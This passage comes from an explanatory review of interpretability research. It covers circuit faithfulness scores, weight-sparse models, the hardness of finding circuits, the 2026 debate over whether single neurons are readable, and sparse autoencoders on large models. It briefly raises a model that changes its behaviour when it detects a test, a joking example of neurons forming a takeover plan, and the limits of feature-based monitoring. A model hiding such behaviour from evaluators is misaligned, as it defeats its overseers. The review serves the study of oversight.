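The explanation led to a correct prediction. Since the model looks for repeated names, repeating the right answer should confuse it. When the researchers inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. Inserting a sentence about John instead caused almost no errors. The researchers concede that someone could have found this trick without the circuit. They also left the neuron blocks out of the analysis, although the model cannot do the task when all the blocks after the first layer are disabled.

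### What an 87 per cent score means

The faithfulness score depends heavily on how researchers measure it. To test a circuit, they have to disable the rest of the model. They can set activations to zero, replace them with an average, or copy in activations from another sentence. They can disable whole heads or only the connections between them, at every word or only at some. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all the same choices.

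Miller and colleagues then retested the indirect-object circuit with several reasonable combinations of these choices. Some gave scores above 100 per cent, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Others gave scores below zero, meaning it favoured the wrong name. One of the high scores is particularly awkward because it came from testing the circuit as Wang and colleagues had described it, as a set of connections at particular words. Their own test had disabled whole heads. When Miller and colleagues disabled connections at those words instead, the typical score was well over 100 per cent.

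Even the choice to average before or after dividing affects the score. Suppose that Mary leads by 4.0 and 0.5 on two prompts in the full model, and by 3.0 and 1.0 in the circuit. Averaging the leads first gives the circuit a score of 2.0 / 2.25, or 89 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 200, which average 138 per cent. Wang and colleagues used the first method, which gave lower scores for their circuit. The average also hid wide variation between prompts, some of which scored tens of thousands of per cent.

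Other circuits have produced similarly strange scores. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a score of 3.48 for one circuit and 0.07 for another in a different model, on a scale where 1 means the circuit matches the full model.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of method partly determines what task the circuit is supposed to do. Setting activations to zero removes the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to include the parts that work this out. Replacing activations with averages over similar sentences preserves that information, so the circuit only has to choose between names. They supported this conclusion with tiny transformers that researchers had built from known programs, so the correct circuits were known. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to fail on these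 models, but all three succeeded perfectly once the researchers used the same kind of intervention to define the correct circuit as to find it. Researchers can therefore resolve part of the disagreement by stating which task they mean. The findings also mean that 87 per cent does not measure how much of the behaviour they have understood.

### Training networks to have smaller circuits

Networks might be easier to explain if engineers trained them with that goal. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025). In an ordinary transformer, each neuron connects to every number in the running state. Gao and colleagues kept only the largest weights after each training step and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

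They tested the models on simple tasks in Python code, such as closing quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, an automatic procedure removed parts of the model until only those needed for a set level of performance were left. The resulting circuits were, on average, about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models that predicted text equally well. A person can follow the whole computation in the quotation-mark circuit. One neuron responds to any opening mark, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the quoted text.

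Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. For a model of fixed size, removing more weights made circuits simpler but performance worse. Larger sparse models gave a better trade-off, but the researchers had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Sparse models take less effort to explain, but they need so much more computation that no company is likely to build a leading model this way. The researchers also made an early attempt to link a sparse model to an existing ordinary one, so that circuits in the first would explain the second. If such links became reliable, companies could keep their efficient models and use the sparse ones only for study.

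### How hard it is to find a circuit

The results so far concern particular networks, but theory can also address whether finding circuits is hard in general. A model with 144 attention heads has 2¹⁴⁴ possible subsets of heads, about 2 followed by 43 zeros, so no computer can try them all. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024), by Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, examines whether a cleverer search could avoid trying every subset. It covers many versions of the problem for networks made of plain layers of neurons, including the search for the smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour.

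Many versions of the problem are at least NP-hard. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem without the running time growing extremely fast as the problem gets larger, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Many versions stayed hard when Adolfi and colleagues limited features such as the depth of the network or the size of the circuit, or when they accepted approximate answers. They also found easier versions that could still be useful. One is to find a circuit that is sufficient for the behaviour and has at least one part whose removal would make it insufficient, even if it is not the smallest such circuit.

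These are worst-case results. They show that no efficient algorithm can find the circuit in every network if, as most researchers believe, NP-hard problems have no efficient solution. A typical proof constructs a hard case by encoding a difficult logic puzzle in a network's weights, so that finding the circuit would solve the puzzle. Trained networks are not built to encode puzzles, and they may have much more regular structure. Blum and Rivest proved a similar result about training in the late 1980s, showing that finding weights that fit a set of examples is NP-hard even for a network of three neurons. Their proof was correct, but it was little guide to the networks and data that people would use, and engineers now train networks with billions of weights every day.

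Researchers can also make the problem easier by looking for a good circuit instead of the smallest one, or by guessing an algorithm and checking it, as Nanda and colleagues did. Weight-sparse training leaves the network with fewer connections to search.

None of this proves that trained networks are easy cases. The indirect-object circuit passed completeness tests that removed random sets of components, but failed when a search looked for bad combinations. Nobody knows whether a better search would have found worse ones. The hardness results therefore have little bearing on whether circuit research can be useful. They matter more to anyone who wants a guarantee, because a shortcut that works on most networks may fail on one with a hidden fault.

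### One network, several explanations

A search may also return more than one answer. For example, one way to compute the rule "exactly one of A and B is true" is to check that at least one is true but not both. Another is to check for A without B, then for B without A, and accept either. Both methods always give the right output.

Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on simple logical rules of this kind and kept them small enough to examine every candidate explanation. They tried two common strategies. One is to find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then interpret it. The other is to start with an algorithm and look for internal states that match its steps. The first strategy turned up several circuits in the same network that gave perfect outputs, and several valid interpretations of a single circuit. With the second,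 different algorithms passed the causal tests on the same network. This is a more serious problem than the Clock and the Pizza, which are different methods in different networks, because here rival accounts of one network all passed the accepted tests.

It is unclear how far this applies to large models, since exhaustive search is possible only in tiny ones. A large model has more places for a false match, but it also performs many tasks, and fewer explanations would account for all of them. The danger also depends on what people want from the explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers may not need a unique explanation if the one they have predicts behaviour and lets them control it. An engineer can use either of two explanations that agree on every input and every intervention, but if they agree only on the inputs someone has tested, one may predict safe behaviour on a new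 input and the other unsafe behaviour. The same concern applies to attribution graphs, which trace how features in a large model influence one another on one prompt.

### Explanations as proofs

A proof would be the most demanding check on an explanation. For the network that adds modulo 113, anyone can prove how accurate it is by running all 12,769 pairs, without understanding how it works. Running every input is impossible for a language model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ inputs just ten tokens long. A practical proof has to use some knowledge of the mechanism to cover many inputs at once.

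Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned explanations of networks into proofs about their accuracy. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of several numbers and wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies, each of which guaranteed a minimum accuracy. The strategies ranged from running a network on every input, which gave its exact accuracy, to using only general facts about its weights, which guaranteed very little. Between these extremes, shorter proofs required more understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations gave better guarantees for a given proof length. Proof length and the strength of the guarantee can therefore be used to measure understanding, without relying on whether an explanation sounds convincing.

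The guarantees weakened because explanations are approximate. A network's weights match the formula plus small errors with no visible pattern, and a proof must cover the case where all these errors push in the harmful direction. If there are 100 independent errors, each no larger than 0.01, they will typically add up to about 0.1 because many cancel, but the proof must allow for 1.0. With more layers, the allowance for each layer carries into the next, and the guarantee can soon become worthless. Certified robustness, which proves that small changes to an input cannot alter the output, faces a similar difficulty.

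The transformers that Gross and colleagues studied had attention but no neuron blocks, which are harder to compress into a short description. Yip and colleagues used their rectangle account to extend the approach to the neuron block of a Pizza network. Their proof takes time proportional to the number of weights, so it does not have to run the network on every input. They counted the proof as a success if its bound on the error was smaller than the quantity the block computes. That standard is enough to show that the explanation captures something real, but a safety guarantee would need far more precision. These networks also do a single arithmetic task with an agreed right answer, whereas nobody has a formula for "harmful" that a proof about a language model could use.

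### Whether large networks allow shortcuts

Some critics doubt that a detailed explanation of a large network could predict its behaviour at all. They borrow the idea of computational irreducibility. Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without simulating every day in between, because the system has a shortcut. An irreducible system has none, so the only way to learn what it will do is to let it run. The argument goes:

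1. Ecosystems and brains are probably irreducible, because their many parts interact in complicated ways and keep creating new situations.
2. An advanced AI system acting in the world would resemble them in these respects.
3. Therefore no study of its internal parts could predict its behaviour more efficiently than running it in the same environment.
4. Robust predictions about new situations would have to come from simplified models, which can answer only limited questions.

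The first two steps rest on analogy, and nobody has proved that any trained language model is irreducible. The wave formula for modular addition is a shortcut for predicting one trained network's output, though critics can reply that people already knew a rule for addition and have none for conversation. Even if the third step is right about exact behaviour, safety engineers often want to know something narrower. For example, they may want to know whether a model contains a mechanism that changes its behaviour when it detects a test, and they could find one without predicting every word the model will write. They can also examine activations while the model runs, which needs no shortcut. The argument is strongest against the hope of inspecting a model once, before release, and knowing how it will act in any environment.

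The argument's last step allows for simplified theories, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* makes the case that one is coming. The 14 researchers who wrote it argue that the obstacle is complexity, since scientists can already inspect every weight and activation and know the exact rule that training follows. They expect a theory like those physicists use to predict the pressure of a gas without tracking each molecule.

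They give five kinds of evidence:

- Mathematicians can fully solve some simplified networks, such as those with several layers but no rule like the one that zeroes negative totals.
- Networks often become easier to analyse in a limit, for example when a layer has infinitely many neurons. Yip and colleagues used this idea when they replaced a sum over neurons with the area under a curve.
- Simple laws describe some overall quantities. The best known are scaling laws, which relate a model's error to its size and the amount of training data.
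- Researchers can separate out the effects of some training settings, and engineers already use this to choose settings for large models by testing small ones.
- Different networks develop similar internal representations.

This is good evidence that training has regularities, and a reason to doubt that trained networks behave like the worst cases in the hardness proofs. The forecast is less well supported. The researchers admit that theory still plays little part in everyday practice, and most of their evidence is about how networks learn, not what a trained network will do with a particular prompt.

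Their theory would also complement circuit research more than replace it. They compare their approach to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and they expect the theory to fail for many small or specially constructed networks, the kind researchers have explained most fully. They also prefer accurate predictions of average behaviour to guarantees about the worst case, which is sensible for most engineering. But a law that predicted a model's average error perfectly could still miss a fault that appears in one conversation in a million. A service handling a hundred million conversations a day would encounter that fault about a hundred times daily.

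## Whether single neurons have readable meanings

To explain a network much larger than the ones that add modulo 113, researchers first have to decide which of its parts to study. Neurons are the obvious candidates, because the network computes with them. But around 2020 many researchers concluded that single neurons were too muddled to interpret. They turned to sparse autoencoders and similar tools, which take extra computation and introduce errors of their own. In October 2026 one of the people who had helped persuade the field to switch argued that switching had been a mistake. If he is right, researchers passed over some of the easier problems and can still make progress with little effort.

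### The cat-and-car neuron

InceptionV1 is an image classifier that Google introduced in 2014. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI described its neuron 4e:55, which responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. It became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron. When the neuron is active, a researcher can't tell whether the network has detected a cat or a car. The weight a later neuron gives it could likewise be there for cats, for cars or for both.

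*Zoom In* also offered an explanation for such mixtures. One layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars. In the next layer, the car signal seemed to spread across several neurons that mainly detected dogs. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues suspected superposition, in which the network could save space by using one neuron for two things that rarely appear together, and later layers could tell them apart by combining several such neurons.

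### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that a small network really does this when its features are rare enough. Their network squeezes a list of *n* features, *x*, into a shorter list of *m* hidden numbers and then tries to rebuild the original:

*x'* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*W* *x* + *b*)

*W* is a table of weights with *m* rows and *n* columns, so *W* *x* gives the *m* hidden numbers. *W*ᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, and it turns the hidden numbers back into *n* numbers. The biases are *b*, and ReLU turns negative totals into zero. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to bring *x'* as close as possible to *x*, counting errors on some features more than others.

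The network had two hidden numbers to represent five features, and how many it stored depended on sparsity, the share of inputs on which a feature is absent. When every feature was always present, the network stored the two most important and dropped the rest. At 80 per cent sparsity it stored four. At 90 per cent it stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

Neighbouring corners are 72° apart. If each direction has length 1, multiplying by *W*ᵀ*W* mixes the features in proportion to the cosines of the angles between their directions. Suppose *b* is −0.31 for every feature.

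| Feature | Total when only 1 is present | Output | Total when 1 and 3 are present | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |

When feature 1 is present alone, the network recovers it at reduced strength. When features 1 and 3 are present together, it misses both and outputs feature 2, which was absent. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives a similar example with words, in which a network that stores "dog" and "heart" this way may output "apple" when both are present.

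Such collisions are rare when the features are rare. If each of the five features is independently present half the time, two or more are present on 81 per cent of inputs. If each is present one time in a hundred, that falls to about 0.1 per cent, and storing five features instead of two is well worth the occasional error. But the first hidden number then responds to all five features, so it looks meaningless to a researcher who examines it on its own.

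The experiment shows that superposition produces polysemantic units, but they can also arise without it. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against inferring superposition from polysemanticity and quotes a glossary by the researcher Neel Nanda that makes the same distinction. Suppose a network has two features, A and B, and two neurons, one with activation A + B and the other with A − B. Both neurons respond to both features, but the network has only as many features as neurons, and half the sum of the two neurons' activations is exactly A. So the cat-and-car neuron could have had a cause other than superposition.

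### What GPT-4 could label in 2023

Cammarata later started a project at OpenAI to label neurons automatically. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. For each neuron, they showed GPT-4 passages that activated it strongly, with its activation on each token, and asked for a short label. Then they gave GPT-4 only the label and had it guess the neuron's activation on every token of other passages, half of which activated the neuron strongly and half of which were random. The label's score was the correlation between the guesses and the real activations.

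For example, if a neuron's activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 2, and the guesses are 0, 0, 5 and 5, the correlation is 0.76. Only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7 per cent, had labels that scored above 0.7. At that level, the guesses account for about half of the variation in activation. On random passages alone, 732 neurons had labels that scored above 0.7.

A neuron may score low because it has no single meaning, because its label is poor, or because GPT-4 is bad at turning a good label into numbers. Labels written by people also scored poorly, which suggests that GPT-4's labels were not the only problem. Many readers took the result as further evidence that studying single neurons was a dead end. In the same year, Anthropic researchers had a person rate the neurons of a small one-layer language model for interpretability on a 14-point scale, and the median neuron scored 0.

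### Cammarata's change of mind

Nick Cammarata withdrew much of this account on 15 October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He now works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, and he calls the essay a working hypothesis. He looked again at the images that activate neuron 4e:55 for one feature they might share, and proposed a V shape. The neuron also responds to fox faces, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes suppress it. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common.

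He also reinterprets the car signal that spread into dog neurons. If the network were storing "car" there, some later neuron should recover it from the combination, but he says none does. He knows of no other published circuit of that kind.

Cammarata's alternative to superposition is recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one pattern during training and branches into related ones. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic, but its history connects the meanings. Another of his examples, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his newsletter, thezvi, is a neuron that responded to text with "pr", to encoded web addresses and to some Bengali. Cammarata found "pr" in the addresses when he decoded them and in the Bengali when he translated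 it.

The two theories make different predictions about small networks. Under superposition, a smaller network should mix more unrelated things in each neuron. Under Cammarata's theory, its neurons should become coarser, with one neuron for all cars where a larger network has several for different kinds. He trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports coarser neurons in the small ones. He also added architectural improvements developed since 2014 to the network. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the original were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100 per cent in the improved version. This is his best evidence, because he changed only the architecture and kept the network's size and training data the same. But it depends on someone's judgement that a neuron is "easily interpretable", and it concerns an image classifier far simpler than current language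 models.

### Why 1.7 per cent and 90 per cent are not comparable

The essay's most quoted figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of its neuron poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. A neuron's poles are its positive activations and its negative ones. Neurons in GPT-2 XL can hardly go below zero, but those in Qwen3-32B multiply two totals, one of which can be negative. Totals of 3 and 2 give an activation of 6, while 3 and −2 give −6. The two poles push the model's running state in opposite directions, so researchers can label each separately.

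He also returned to GPT-2 XL. The Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he used modern AI tools to study a random sample of 500 neurons and found one main meaning in about 70 per cent of them.

| | GPT-2 XL, 2023 | GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Qwen3-32B, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Neuron | Neuron | Neuron pole |
| What counts | Guesses from the label correlate above 0.7 with real activations | One main meaning | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
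| Coverage | All 307,200 | Random sample of 500 | Preliminary audits |
| Result | 1.7 per cent | About 70 per cent | About 90 per cent |

The first and last columns differ in model, unit and criterion. Counting poles instead of neurons could by itself raise the figure. A neuron that detected French at one pole and chess at the other would count as two successes, but in a count of neurons it would be polysemantic. If 90 per cent of poles have a single meaning, and the two poles of a neuron are independent, both poles have a single meaning in only 81 per cent of neurons.

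The middle column removes the difference in models, but the criteria still differ, and the later one is much easier to meet. A neuron may have a clear main meaning even if its label gives too little information about how strongly it responds to each token. With 500 neurons, the sampling error is only about 4 percentage points either way, so a larger sample would not resolve this problem. Mowshowitz writes in thezvi that there was no "apples-to-apples jump" from 1.7 to 90 per cent.

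Cammarata acknowledges that the figures depend on what counts as "one thing" and on how many weak activations an auditor includes. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He added a single figure because early readers felt lost without one, and he asks people to treat it as a rough guide.

### Loose labels and missing combinations

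Reactions to the essay varied widely. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon thought people might remember it as "a major moment in scientific history". Nanda, who led the study of modular addition and now leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, called it interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him.

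A one-meaning label for a neuron is good evidence only if it predicts new cases that its author hadn't seen. In *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a favourable review in Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball imagines a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, which seem unrelated until someone realises that Italy produces all of them. Ball means this as an example of a meaning that people would overlook. But an ingenious reader, or a language model with plenty of time, could probably find a link this loose between almost any six things, much as Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found patterns in random directions. The V-shape reading does pass a small test on new cases, since the *Hindustan Times* article reports that the neuron doesn't respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

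Nanda's other objection would apply even if every label were right. He worries that neurons active together could do something their separate labels don't reveal. In his deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects and one for socks could together form part of a plan to take over the world. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, and far more groups of three or more. According to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of top models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent can both be right, because researchers could know what most neurons represent without knowing how the model works. Christopher Potts of Stanford University, who generally defends interpretability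 research, told reporters that the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier.

Cammarata replies that explanations constrain one another, as the answers in a crossword do. Each neuron gets inputs from neurons that already have labels, so a wrong label should eventually conflict with the labels around it. He therefore thinks that explaining a whole network could be easier than explaining only the parts people worry about, though he calls this larger claim highly speculative.

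Any audit of neurons is also limited in what it can show, because superposition and polysemanticity are different things. GPT-2 XL's running state holds 1,600 numbers per token, so at most 1,600 directions in it can be at right angles to one another, but each of the model's 307,200 neurons adds its own direction to that state. Even if every neuron had a single clear meaning, the state could therefore still hold many features in superposition. Researchers could then avoid that problem by studying what the neurons add to the state, without having to separate its contents afterwards.

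The essay was not peer reviewed, and Goodfire, which investors valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026, would benefit if the claims held up. Both are reasons to look for independent measurements.

### Measurements since October

Goodfire's promised technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, 2026), came out on 10 November. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which has many separate blocks of neurons and uses only some of them on each token. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in these blocks to zero on each pass, the model's prediction error rose by 2.9 per cent. That supports judging neurons mainly by their strong activations. But prediction error is an average over all kinds of text, so a small rise could hide serious damage to a rare behaviour.

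To see what each neuron does in context, they then traced which earlier neurons activate it and which later ones use its output, and sorted its activations into groups they call modes. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered overwhelmingly more than the others. They concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Finally, they had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions, which they tested in three ways:

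- A second model used the description to decide whether a passage would activate the neuron, and was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model guessed the neuron's activations token by token. The researchers switched the neuron off, put the guesses in its place, and recovered 73 per cent of the damage that such a replacement could repair. This test covered only strong activations.
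- The agents wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

These are better tests than asking whether a label sounds right, and they address part of Nanda's complaint about loose criteria. But the 95 per cent figure is less impressive than it looks, because random text rarely has anything to do with a particular neuron. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in 1 passage out of 1,000, and its description misclassifies 5 per cent of the passages that activate it and 5 per cent of those that do not. In 100,000 passages, the description would match 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron and 4,995 that do not. A harder test would use passages close to the neuron's topic that leave it inactive.

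A second group, Jasmine Shone and Dunlap, studied what neurons contribute to the output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), a project from a research fellowship at Anthropic. A neuron always adds the same direction to the running state, scaled by its activation, and they used the Jacobian lens to read those directions. One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for prompts about the apostle John as the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic if judged only by the prompts it responds to. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

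This independently supports the idea that neurons have more coherent functions than their inputs suggest, but it measures something narrower than Cammarata's 90 per cent. Someone reading a single neuron also still can't tell which John the neuron represents. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, and that most of these neurons represented related concepts. Facts are therefore spread across many neurons but still readable, at least when researchers know which fact to look for. In a second article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

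Some of the evidence is older than the essay. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that circuits made of neurons could be as small as circuits made of learned features, and that about 100 neurons could control a model's behaviour on a grammatical task. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined transcoders, second networks trained to imitate a block of neurons using a few features at a time. Many of the learned features were copies of single neurons. The others changed when the researchers retrained the transcoder from a different random start, which is a reason to doubt that they are the model's own parts. But these others also included many interpretable concepts that no single neuron represented, so a catalogue of neurons alone would miss them.

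*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found the opposite in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. It compared the network's most important neurons with its principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The principal components accounted for more of the network's behaviour, and people in a user study understood them better. Cammarata could answer that AlexNet has the kind of old architecture he blames for messy neurons, but his claim would then apply only to modern networks.

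*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), provides the most direct evidence on how the work grows with model size. The study took the 2.9 per cent rise in error as a limit and measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep for each token to stay within it. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons because it has so many more in total. Goodfire's model, which needed only 7.8 per cent, may have been an unusually favourable case. The study counts neurons but does not examine what they mean, so it can't refute the claim that each has one main job. Its results suggest that a full explanation of one prediction involves more parts as models grow, even if each part becomes easier to label.

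### A test that would decide it

Repeating the 2023 scoring on GPT-2 XL with current tools would do the most to settle what single neurons mean. The testers would keep the 0.7 threshold and the same mix of passages, add near misses, and test random directions as well as neurons. If most neurons passed and few random directions did, the 1.7 per cent figure would have been mainly due to the limits of the 2023 tools, and researchers could return to studying neurons with some confidence. If only a few per cent of neurons passed, "one main meaning" would be too vague a description to predict what neurons do.

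Testing Nanda's point about combinations would require a different experiment. One team would label all the neurons involved in some behaviour. A second team would use only those labels and the connections between the neurons to predict what the model does on unfamiliar inputs and when particular neurons are switched off. A third team would make the same predictions from the model's outputs alone. If the second team did no better than the third, readable neurons would be of little use for safety, even if many of them had a single meaning.

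## Features and circuits measured in large language models

To tell how much of a model they understand, researchers need a list of parts that covers the model and a measure of what the list leaves out. Sparse autoencoders, unlike a set of neuron labels, offer both. They rebuild the model's activations from a dictionary of learned features, and researchers can measure the difference between the rebuilt activations and the real ones. It is unclear whether that difference is a good measure of understanding.

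### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder starts from *x*, the list of activations at one point in the model. Its encoder has a row of weights for each feature and calculates how active the feature is:

*f* = ReLU(*W* *x* + *c*)

Here *W* holds the encoder's weights and *c* its biases. On any one token nearly all the numbers in *f* are zero, so researchers call *f* a sparse code. The decoder holds a direction for each feature, *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on. It multiplies each direction by the feature's activation and adds everything up, together with a constant *b*:

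*x̂* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make this loss as small as possible, averaged over many tokens:

loss = |*x* − *x̂*|² + λ × (*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The squared distance between *x* and *x̂* is the reconstruction error. The rest is the sparsity penalty, written here for directions of length 1. The researcher chooses λ, which sets the strength of the penalty.

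Suppose a model has only two activations, *x* = (2, 1.2), and the dictionary has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder's weights for each feature are the same as that feature's direction, and each feature has a bias of −0.2. Let *b* be zero and λ be 0.4.

| Feature | Total before ReLU | Activation | Contribution to *x̂* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 | (1.8, 0) |
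| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | (0, 1.0) |
| 3 | −2.36 | 0 | (0, 0) |

The rebuilt activations are (1.8, 1.0). The squared error is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 and the penalty is 0.4 × 2.8 = 1.12, so the loss is 1.20. Feature activations of exactly 2 and 1.2 would rebuild *x* perfectly, but the loss would be 1.28. The penalty therefore makes the autoencoder's feature activations too small, a fault called shrinkage.

The usual score is the share of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the squared error to the total squared variation in the activations. If the average activation were zero, the score on this one input would be 1 − 0.08 / 5.44, or 98.5 per cent.

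### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tried the method on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion sets of activations. One feature responded to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share was 98 per cent where the feature was strongly active and 25 per cent where it was barely active. The neuron that matched the feature best responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

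They also put the rebuilt activations back into the model to test how well it still predicted text. The dictionary they studied most, with 4,096 features, recovered 79 per cent of the improvement in prediction that the neurons provide, and one with 131,072 features recovered 94.5 per cent.

Eight months later Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three dictionaries on the model's running state halfway through the layers. Many of the features were dead, meaning they never activated across a sample of 10 million tokens.

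| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Live |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2 per cent | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35 per cent | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65 per cent | 12 million |

Each dictionary used an average of fewer than 300 features per token and explained at least 65 per cent of the variance at the one layer examined.

Some of the features had clear effects on the model. One was active on misspelled variable names in three programming languages and on division by zero, but not on a misspelling in an English sentence. When the researchers set it to three times its maximum while the model read correct code, the model predicted an error message. When they set it to a large negative value on faulty code, the model predicted the output that correct code would have given. This is good evidence, but only about one feature, which the researchers had chosen for close study.

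A feature's label is less reliable when the feature is only weakly active. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critic's reading notes, objects to names such as "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" because that feature is active mostly on tokens in text that has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had already acknowledged that weak activations are less specific, but argued that strong ones affect behaviour most and that setting weak ones to zero need not add much error. That argument is reasonable for explaining typical outputs but helps less with monitoring, because an engineer who set the alarm threshold low enough to catch faint signs of a dangerous topic would get mostly false alarms.

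Explained variance can also make a dictionary look better than it is, because the part of the activations that the dictionary misses may matter a lot to the model's predictions. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4. When they replaced one layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

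### Why rare concepts cost so much

Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them in their largest dictionary. Whether a concept had its own feature depended mostly on how often it came up in text. The chance of having one passed 50 per cent at a frequency slightly below 1 divided by the number of live features in the dictionary. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would therefore need a dictionary with about a billion live features to have an even chance of getting its own.

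The computation needed to train an autoencoder grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. If each concept must also appear a fixed number of times in the training data, the data has to grow in proportion to the number of features. Going from 12 million live features to a billion, an 83-fold increase, would then take 83 times the data and nearly 7,000 times the computation. Templeton and colleagues expect that finding every feature in every layer by current methods would take much more computation than training the model did. They call this untenable and say the field needs far more efficient algorithms.

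These figures also lower the estimate that follows from Amodei's remarks. His 30 million features are roughly the size of the largest dictionary, including dead features. The 12 million live features would cover about 1 per cent of the billion concepts he guesses there are. That is probably too pessimistic, since a combination of features can represent a concept that has no feature of its own. For example, features for "large city that is not a capital" and "in New York State" together identify New York City. But an engineer searching the dictionary for a rare danger would have to know which combination to look for.

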